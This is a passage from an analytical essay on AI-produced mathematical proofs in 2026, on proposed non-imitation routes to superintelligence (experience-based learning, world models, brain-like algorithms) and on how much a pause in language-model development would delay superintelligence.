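Experts have had time to examine only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 papers in his field, found seven relevant, and found a Lean proof for one, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. As of late November, Infobae still counted three withdrawals and mentioned other papers that OpenAI had corrected because errors had invalidated their conclusions. Nobody has refuted the collection as a whole, but the headline number is the company's claim rather than a count of accepted theorems.

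The best-checked result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros in question have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver of the region where zeros might lie. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so there is little room to prove the wrong thing by accident. Human experts have also worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This result did not come from the fixed procedure, and people edited the paper for readability.

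A proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, is much less well verified. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result simplified his work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, adds that the proof had not yet passed review.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the code the next day and found every step valid. Unless every checker has an undiscovered bug, the proof is correct.

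thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reprints part of a letter in which Alpöge credits himself with a large share of the early work. He writes that he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and that he found the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He thought one of Claude's suggestions, about how long a certain chain of transformations should be, would astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and his account doesn't show how far Claude would have got without his starting point.

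In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a Millennium Prize question about the mathematics behind particle physics. This claim can't yet count as evidence because, according to the Hindustan Times, the company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.

### New ideas or new combinations?

Mathematicians disagree about how original this work is. TechSpot reports that in January 2026, some said an AI solution to an Erdős problem resembled earlier human work. Bloom thinks many of the Erdős problems AI solved early on were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including one about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, and calls their solution a watershed. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old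 Math Problem*, a mathematician credited the model that solved the distance problem with ingenious and original ideas.

The largest results all clearly build on earlier human work. The Navier–Stokes proof completes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method. According to Leech and colleagues, the 7/8 paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. It also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes. Alpöge calls the argument for the Riemann hypothesis a descendant of one by the mathematician Stepanov. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called that proof largely a victory of human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built.

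Human proofs also build on earlier work, so this doesn't separate the machines from good mathematicians as clearly as it first appears to. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had overlooked, and that experts can need a long time to tell a new idea from repackaged work. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection would still be a combination of existing mathematics, though apparently one that is very hard to find.

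The experiments by Abreu and colleagues did not show whether a model could pick out useful combinations by itself. The systems of 2026 found some that specialists had missed for decades. In 2023, Cunningham could find no clear example of a question that a language model can answer and no person can, and these results provide examples.

None of these systems has founded a field in Byrnes's sense, with its own concepts and questions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark tests only whether a model can solve problems, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. The October papers may contain some evidence about whether a model can do that part. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that certain questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected the model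 had come up with them itself. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked.

### Outside mathematics

Other fields offer fewer clear cases, because checking takes longer and people are more closely involved. One of the clearest is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. Language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. The models' weights stayed fixed during the search, so the improvement came from the models' suggestions and the selection among them. AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a computer can score the solutions.

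Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but this case is much harder to interpret. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed something useful, but the case isn't evidence of a discovery that nobody had been close to making.

Persuasion tests skill rather than discovery. In a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and co-authors reported that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did. A system could do this in several ways, for instance by drawing on the arguments of thousands of writers, which is close to the selection that Abreu and colleagues describe. The result shows that the systems outperformed leading practitioners, but it does not show that they had any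 idea that people lacked.

In July 2026, Kirgis and co-authors reported giving AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and the models were older than those behind the autumn's proofs. Still, the failures fit the rest of the record, in which the strongest results come from exactly stated problems whose solutions a machine can grade.

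### Separating imitation from the rest

All the leading systems in this record were trained further after imitation, in OpenAI's case with reinforcement learning. They then worked for hours or days with tools, and often with a checker that rejected bad attempts. OpenAI has revealed almost nothing about how it trained the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, except that a new training run began on 28 August and was still running in September.

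The discoveries therefore show that a system that begins with imitation can go beyond what people already know. But nobody has shown that imitation alone produced any of them, so there may still be a limit to what imitation alone can do. Byrnes could accept every proof and attribute it to reinforcement learning and search. Someone more optimistic about imitation could reply that reinforcement learning only made the base model's abilities more reliable, as several of the pass@k studies found on easier problems.

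An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train one base model on text that people wrote and fine-tune it on human-written examples of Lean proofs and tool use. They would then make a copy and train the copy further with reinforcement learning. Both versions would attempt the same open conjectures, once with a single try and once with many tries and a Lean checker to pick out any success:

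| | One try, no feedback | Many tries, with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitation only** | A success would show that imitation is enough by itself | A success would show that imitation and search are enough together |
| **Imitation, then reinforcement learning** | Successes that the imitator can't match would show what the rewards added | Successes found only here would show that the combination was needed |

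Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of computing before the test begins, so the imitator should get extra tries that use the same amount. Otherwise the copy trained with reinforcement learning might do better only because it had done its searching in advance. The training text would also have to exclude material written by other models, since by 2026 the web contains a lot of reasoning that models learned through reinforcement learning.

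The 68 Erdős conjectures are probably too hard for this purpose, because the test couldn't distinguish the two versions if both scored zero. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a set of 492 open conjectures about number sequences, which are less mathematically interesting but would give a weaker model more chances to succeed. Open problems have an advantage over the competition questions used in most pass@k studies, because they have no known solutions that a model could have memorised.

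No company seems to have published such a comparison, and few outsiders have a base model strong enough to make it informative. If the imitator with a checker solved nearly as many conjectures as the copy trained with reinforcement learning, that training would seem mainly to save computing. If it solved almost none, even with the extra tries, the autumn's proofs would be due much more to learning from results than to learning from people.

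## Which other routes to superintelligence are proposed, and how near are they?

Several prominent researchers expect superintelligence to come from a system that learns mainly from sources other than human text. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Yann LeCun have each founded a company to build such a system. Byrnes expects it to come from an algorithm like the brain's, and hopes that nobody finds it soon. None of these routes has yet produced anything with the breadth of a language model, so estimates of how near they are depend heavily on analogies and guesses.

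### Learning from an agent's own experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities, but probably can't by itself produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields, mainly because human data can't contain theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered yet. They want agents to learn from data they generate by acting, which can keep improving as the agents do.

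Such an agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting years, rather than many short conversations like a chatbot. It would act through computers and instruments, for instance by operating a telescope or a laboratory robot arm. It would plan by predicting the consequences of its actions, and might learn to reason in ways that don't resemble human language.

Silver and Sutton would also give it "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened. They think preference training caps performance because people judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so training can't reward a strategy whose value the judges don't see. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. For a goal such as "improve my fitness", a separate network could combine measurements of heart rate, sleep and steps into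 a reward, and the user's later satisfaction could correct how it combines them.

Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But it had human proofs to start from and a checker that could judge every attempt immediately. Grounded rewards would be much scarcer in most other work. A language tutor with a million students, each taking three exams a year, would get three million results a year, and each result would depend on many things besides the tutoring. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug would still need slow real-world trials, and suggest that such delays could slow AI progress.

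In 2025, Silver and Sutton called the transition to this kind of learning imminent. The mathematical systems of 2026 partly fit their description. These systems learned from rewards as well as from people, but they worked on problems for hours or days and did not keep learning over years. Silver and Sutton count any adaptation by trial and error as reinforcement learning, even if it happens only in a model's context, so a language model could be the starting point for the agents they describe.

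Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly around $1 billion, according to *Learning from Experience* (2026). Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that the two consider synthetic data "a big mistake". The investment shows that some investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the method works.

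### LeCun's world models

LeCun told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. In his 2024 Harvard lecture, he argued that errors build up in generated text and proposed an alternative based on a world model, a network that predicts how the world will change if the system takes a certain action.

A world model f takes the system's representation of the current situation, s, and a possible action, a, and predicts the next situation, f(s, a). A planner tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks one whose predicted outcome is close to its goal, such as a cup on the right shelf. With an accurate enough world model, a planner could choose actions that nobody has taken before, whereas an imitator needs examples of people doing something similar.

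LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts the present and the future into lists of numbers and learns to predict the future's list from the present's. The lists can omit details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf in a video of a windy street will move. A network trained to predict them would waste much of its capacity. Developers have to prevent the network from converting every video into the same list, which would make its predictions perfect but the network useless.

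Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. This shows that planning with a learned world model can work, though moving objects around a table is much simpler than founding a company. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to pursue this approach at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

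The robot recordings were necessary because ordinary video doesn't show what the system's own actions would do. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025) argues more generally that watching video passively doesn't teach an agent how to act, but that an agent interacting with the world can test and revise its ideas about causes. A world model for business or science would presumably need records of what happened after many different decisions, and these are much harder to collect than videos of robot arms.

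### Sutskever's later view

In 2023, Sutskever argued that a good enough predictor could extrapolate to the behaviour of a person far more capable than any real one. He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he stressed how much worse current models generalise than people do.

Sutskever described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it. The other practises for only 100 hours, also does well, and goes on to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first student, partly because developers design reinforcement-learning tasks with benchmarks in mind.

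The superintelligence he described would be more like a very gifted teenager than a finished expert. It would start a job without knowing how to do it and learn quickly while working. He expected a system that learns as well as a person, and could then surpass people, within five to 20 years. He said he had ideas about how to get there but could not discuss them. His diagnosis is close to Byrnes's, but he has not published a method, so outsiders can't judge how near he is to a solution.

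### Byrnes's case for brain-like AI

Byrnes argues that the human brain proves a better learning algorithm exists. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm running on about 100 million similar units. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

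Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works. A complete and correct theory would let someone write a program that does everything the cortex does, but existing simulations are toy models, so he infers that important parts of the cortex's algorithm are still unknown.

Byrnes thinks that with this algorithm, nobody would need to develop a separate AI for each kind of work. Similarly, a person given an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets better at using it within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. Many people who expect language models to reach superintelligence think instead that AI systems will eventually do that development work themselves.

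Byrnes's clearest case of learning without an example to copy is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created together. He says a language model trained from scratch without any grammatical text would not start writing grammatically. The sign language shows that people can create structure that is absent from what they observe. It is weaker evidence for a simple general algorithm, because many linguists think children are born with some specific preparation for grammar.

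His estimate of the computing power is startlingly low. He guesses that training a human-level AI from scratch would take about one consumer gaming graphics card, and a thousandth of the training compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so that would be 2 × 10²²:

| Hardware | Assumed operations per second | Time for 2 × 10²² operations |
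|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | 10¹⁴ | about 6 years |
| Ten data-centre chips | 10¹⁶ | about 23 days |

Byrnes suggests that training on one card might take many months, so he must have in mind either a faster card or a smaller training run. He expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks, which fits the calculation better. He bases the underlying guess on his reading of what computations the brain performs, and nobody can test it properly without the algorithm.

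He also guesses that getting from the first system of this kind that is clearly relevant to human-level AI to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. AI 2027, a forecast based on language models, puts the comparable figure at millions of person-years. He expects this stage to last at most about two years, which is enough time for fifteen people to do 30 person-years of work.

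Byrnes bases this guess on his comparison with AlphaZero, because a brain-like system couldn't become useful early by copying what people know. He thinks that by the time it could use language and do intellectual work that language models can't, it would already have overcome every obstacle to superintelligence he can think of. Researchers could then scale it up, and if they got stuck, they could look for the missing details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

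On this view, most of the work comes before anyone notices that the method is important. Byrnes said in 2025 that the new paradigm would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, but stressed that nobody knows. From what he knew of current research, he doubted it would arrive sooner, but he didn't rule it out, because language models went from nonexistent in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023.

### Would someone have found it already?

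An algorithm this powerful would be worth a fortune, and Byrnes concedes that profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years. But he gives a few examples of ones that did, including wheels on suitcases. He also notes that the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved despite a $1 million prize, and says this difficulty doesn't necessarily mean the eventual proof will be complicated.

The proof announced in November 2026 supports his comparison in one way, because it built on existing methods that mathematicians had failed to extend this far. But it also counts against his prediction that language models will help find the new paradigm only as ordinary research tools, such as search engines and programming libraries, do now. If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude contributed far more than that to the proof. Language models might make a similar contribution to the search for a new learning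 algorithm, in which case Byrnes's 5 to 25 years could be too long.

### Mixing the new method with imitation

Even if the algorithm exists, it may not appear as suddenly as Byrnes expects. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* argued that researchers would have a weaker version first and would combine it with language models, or train it on human data, to get results sooner. The brain learns from far less text than a language model does, but a brain-like algorithm might do better if its developers adapted it to use the larger amount. Its abilities would then rise more gradually. The commenter added that the core of a modern language model would fit into a 30-page guide, yet took many years of research to develop.

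Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a woman named Alice automatically repeats whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. Predicting what Bob would say is useful to her, but having to repeat it would probably interfere with her own understanding. Byrnes therefore expects any system that includes imitation to do no better than language models. The commenter answered that language models don't just repeat what they read, since training on random code improves them in many other contexts.

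The evidence from games supports the commenter, at least for complicated tasks. AlphaStar achieved almost nothing without human examples, and did best when those examples also guided its reinforcement learning. Byrnes can point to AlphaGo Zero, which needed no human games, but AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of the game and could practise without limit.

Another reader noted that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm might consist of many separate innovations, perhaps 20. Researchers might then need a long time to find the later ones. Byrnes answered that a partial version of the algorithm wouldn't do anything impressive that language models can't already do.

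This reply depends on his counting the 0 to 30 person-years from when the new system does impressive things that language models can't. As language models improve, the new system has to be better before the count begins, so less work remains afterwards. The new system could catch up with language models slowly without contradicting his estimate, although most people would call that gradual progress.

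Going beyond human level might also take much more computing power. From AlphaZero's results, the commenter estimated that going from a skilled Go player to strongly superhuman play, a gap he measured as 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, takes 30 to 300 times more compute. Around the level of the best people, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the whole gap would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or about 38,000 times more compute, which would require a large data centre instead of Byrnes's one graphics card. Companies already own data centres of that size, so this would delay a group with access to one much less than a group without.

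### What AI researchers said in 2025

For its report, AAAI asked AI researchers how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks. Most (76%) answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students.

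The 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents could skip topics. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI. The result is also weak evidence of what companies' own researchers think, who can see unpublished work but may have an incentive to be optimistic.

The survey question covered all current approaches, but Fortune presented the result as support for LeCun's view of language models, and The Decoder titled its article *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The question also left unclear whether new ways of using reinforcement learning would count as scaling up. AAAI published the report in March 2025, so the respondents answered without having seen later progress.

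Many of them seem to have had another route in mind that relies on symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The mathematical results of 2026 partly fit this view, since the best-verified ones combined language models with a symbolic proof checker. The survey shows that most respondents doubted the current path, but not that they agreed on another one or thought it was near.

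### How long until the next advance?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander challenged the common view that superintelligence must be far away if AI needs a new paradigm. He estimated the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again.

Suppose the last advance of a certain size came A years ago and the next one will come t years from now. If today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval between them, the share of the interval that has already passed, A/(A + t), is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The chance that the next advance comes within t years is then

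P = t / (t + A)

Setting P to one half gives t = A, and setting it to one quarter gives t = A/3. This reproduces Alexander's figures for the transformer and for deep learning. The last row applies the same formula to an older advance on his list:

| Size of the advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
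| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | about 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

How near these routes are depends mostly on which row applies. Alexander argues that the next paradigm will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. He therefore doesn't expect to need an advance as large as the one in the last row. That seems reasonable for LeCun's proposal, which already uses deep learning, but less certain for Byrnes's, because nobody knows how different the brain's algorithm is.

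Alexander's own list allows a rough test of the formula. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given an even chance of another major advance by 1985. The next advance on his list, deep learning, came in 2010. The formula gave a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so this doesn't refute it, but it shows that an advance can come long after the date by which it had an even chance. In 2014, four years after deep learning, the formula would have given an even chance of another advance by 2018, and the transformer arrived in 2017.

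The assumption about today's place in the interval isn't based on any knowledge of the field, such as the fact that far more researchers work on AI now than in 1976. Alexander thinks this growth will shorten the wait, so he treats his estimate as an upper bound. The one-in-four figure doesn't depend much on the exact rule. If advances as big as the transformer arrived at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years would be 1 − e^(−3/9), or about 28%.

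The bigger problem is that an advance as large as the transformer may not remove the obstacle to superintelligence. If only half of such advances would, the chance that the next one leads to superintelligence drops from one in four to one in eight. A new method may also need years of further work. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander says most of that time went into scaling up, which companies could now do quickly with the hardware they have. But his list also includes training on human feedback in 2022 and chains of thought in 2024, so the transformer needed further discoveries as well as more hardware.

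He adds that companies will have little reason to switch while scaling still works, and that if it stops working they will try the proposals they already have until one succeeds. His prediction assumes one of those proposals is good enough. Byrnes thinks researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the brain's algorithm without finding it, so he would expect the companies to have no workable proposal ready.

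Alexander's argument refutes the claim that superintelligence must be far off if it requires a new paradigm. His formula gives a 36% chance of an advance the size of the transformer within five years. Byrnes and Sutskever expected a longer wait, but both of their ranges begin at five years.

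## Would pausing language-model development delay superintelligence?

Pausing language-model development could delay superintelligence even if language models never reach it themselves, because people may use them to build a system that does. If language models are the fastest route, a pause could still cause only a short delay, because another route may be nearly as fast. The effect of a pause therefore depends both on which routes work and on how they affect each other.

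### Two routes and a ten-year pause

Suppose that language models would reach superintelligence in year L and some other route would reach it in year B. Superintelligence arrives in whichever year comes first. If a pause sets language models back by d years and shifts the other route by s years (a negative s means it comes sooner), then

delay = min(L + d, B + s) − min(L, B)

The dates below are invented. In the middle column, language models would reach superintelligence in 2030 and the other route would reach it in 2036. The right-hand column reverses these dates. The pause lasts ten years.

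| Effect of the pause on the other route | Language models ahead | Other route ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2036, six years late | 2030, no delay |
| It loses useful tools and slips two years | 2038, eight years late | 2032, two years late |
| Freed researchers speed it up | 2032, two years late | 2028, two years early |

In the last row, the researchers bring the other route forward by four years in the middle column but only two in the right-hand column. The gain is smaller in the right-hand column because four years would put superintelligence in 2026, before the pause could have had any effect.

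When language models are ahead, the gap between the routes limits the delay. In the first row, the last four years of the pause add no delay because the other route has already led to superintelligence. When the other route is ahead, the delay depends only on s, not on the length of the pause. The pause can still cause a two-year delay in that case, even if language models could never reach superintelligence. Someone who thinks language models won't lead to superintelligence therefore has to estimate s before concluding that a pause would make no difference.

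Someone who thinks both orders are equally likely would expect an average delay of five years if the other route loses its tools, but no delay if freed researchers speed that route up.

### If imitation is enough

If more imitation learning would be enough to reach superintelligence, a pause on large training runs would limit one of the main things developers need, computing power, but they could still improve their algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year.

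Multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms gives what researchers call effective compute. Suppose that superintelligence needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest model, and that a pause freezes training compute for as long as necessary:

| Scenario | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to reach 1,000 times | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 times | 2.7 | |
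| Pause, algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 3 times | 6.3 | 3.6 years |
| Pause, algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 1.5 times | 17.0 | 14.4 years |

The thousandfold requirement is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on whether algorithms keep improving when training runs stop growing.

Gundlach and colleagues give the best reason to expect a slowdown. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the network design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate a 352-fold advantage for an early form of the Transformer. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains the researchers could reconstruct.

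Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from using the same few ideas at larger scales, where they save more compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. But their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. Their study also covers progress only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

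Evidence on where new ideas come from supports the opposite conclusion. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute the original researchers needed for each. Either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 or a cap of eight H100s, a type of data-centre chip, would still have allowed about half of them. Nine needed almost no computation to test, in several cases because they produced mathematically identical results more efficiently. The Transformer, the most valuable idea in Gundlach's study, would have been possible under the chip limit, since its inventors used a single machine with eight much weaker chips.

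Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed the compute that researchers spent on ideas that failed. Compute requirements also grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow research, although it would be far below what companies use to train their largest models.

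The two studies are compatible, because inventing a method can take far less compute than benefiting from it. During a pause, researchers could still invent something like the Transformer, but they would gain less from it. They might also overlook it, since Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive in small models.

Researchers would probably also look for different methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large scales because their budgets were growing. With a fixed budget, they would have more reason to look for methods that get better results from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3 as a model that came close to the frontier despite limits on its developers' hardware. It concludes that even the strictest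 hardware controls would not stifle progress in language models.

If imitation is enough, a pause on large training runs would probably delay superintelligence by years, but better algorithms would gradually make the pause less effective. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A model that needs 100 times the permitted compute would fit within the limit after about four years at the slowest rate, or about one year at the fastest. He thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

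### If imitation is a first stage

If imitation only prepares a model for other training, developers could keep improving existing base models during a pause on new ones, either through reinforcement learning or by letting them work longer on each problem. The delay would then depend on whether today's base models are good enough to build on.

Pausing base-model development would probably slow the later stages of training as well, since Zhao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning achieved more when it started from a larger model. But a pause that covered only the final training of base models would affect a fairly small part of developers' work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments.

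Existing models might also help developers improve the next ones even if training compute does not grow. Cunningham and colleagues define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one in which AI speeds up its own progress while the number of human researchers, the training compute and all other outside inputs stay fixed. If such an acceleration had begun before a pause, freezing training compute would not by itself stop progress from speeding up.

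They work out how much models would have to help. Better models make research more productive, more research produces better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better models. The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × research gain per point of capability × points of capability per improvement in algorithms > 1

The first number is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score, which gives the third number. The middle number must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that a model that scores one point higher would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

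They estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and spreading that gain over 16 points gives roughly 9% a point. The product of the three numbers is therefore about 0.6. At that value, the loop would help progress for a while, but progress would gradually slow unless people or compute were added.

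This is a very rough calculation. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, it refers to a different model (Claude Mythos Preview), and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. On the other hand, an average over the whole period could hide a recent rise. They report several signs of one:

- When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
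- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Evidence from a more controlled task suggests that the help soon runs out. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had an AI agent look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human work kept producing gains for longer. The agent's results come from a single run, so they don't establish a general limit.

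How long a pause would delay superintelligence may depend heavily on when the pause starts. Today's models seem to need more compute and human work to keep progress accelerating, so limiting compute should still slow progress. If models become good enough to sustain that acceleration themselves, a later pause that limited only training compute would cause a shorter delay.

### If another kind of learning is needed

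If superintelligence requires a kind of learning other than imitation, pausing language-model development would affect its timing only indirectly. Language models could be speeding up work on that other kind of learning by providing research tools and attracting money for chips, or slowing it down by attracting people who would otherwise work on it.

**Research tools.** A pause on new models would cause less delay if researchers could keep using the existing ones. Suppose that the other route needs 12 more years of work without AI help, eight with today's models, which make researchers 1.5 times as fast, and six with the better models that a pause would prevent, which would make them twice as fast. A pause would then delay that route by two years if today's models stayed in use, or by six if they were withdrawn.

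How much AI actually speeds up research is uncertain. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But writing code is only one part of research, and more code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries.

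AI may help work on a new learning algorithm less than these figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. They think AI agents may remain weaker at major breakthroughs, such as methods that let a system learn efficiently in a new environment. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to provide something close to this ability. But Cunningham and colleagues also describe a scenario in which a system that is good only at optimising benchmarks discovers an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its weights while in use. One such discovery could matter more than years of modest help with programming.

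Better language models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and cite estimates that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year and the world's AI computing power about 3.3-fold. The companies still get most of their money from investors rather than customers, so a pause could quickly reduce spending on chips if investors concluded that the next generation of models would not arrive.

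A shortage of data centres would delay some routes to superintelligence more than others. The systems that Silver and LeCun want to build use deep learning and would probably need a lot of computing power. Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a brain-like system, in which case the shortage would hardly slow its inventor. A large supply of chips would matter more after the invention. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs when the first one appears.

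**Researchers.** François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, and LeCun have both argued that language models draw talent and money away from other approaches. If they are right, a pause could make superintelligence arrive sooner. Even a small shift of researchers could matter. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 researchers work on another approach. If a pause led a tenth of the remaining 980 to join them, that approach would have 118 researchers, almost six times as many. They wouldn't progress six times as fast, because some work would overlap and some steps would have to wait for earlier ones.

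A pause would not necessarily speed up work on other approaches. Many people who train language models have skills that another approach might not need, and some would continue to improve existing models. The success of language models may also have increased the money available for AI as a whole. Investors funded Silver's company during the language-model boom, which suggests that language models have not taken all the money. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers would change fields, so it is uncertain whether a pause would speed up or slow down other approaches.

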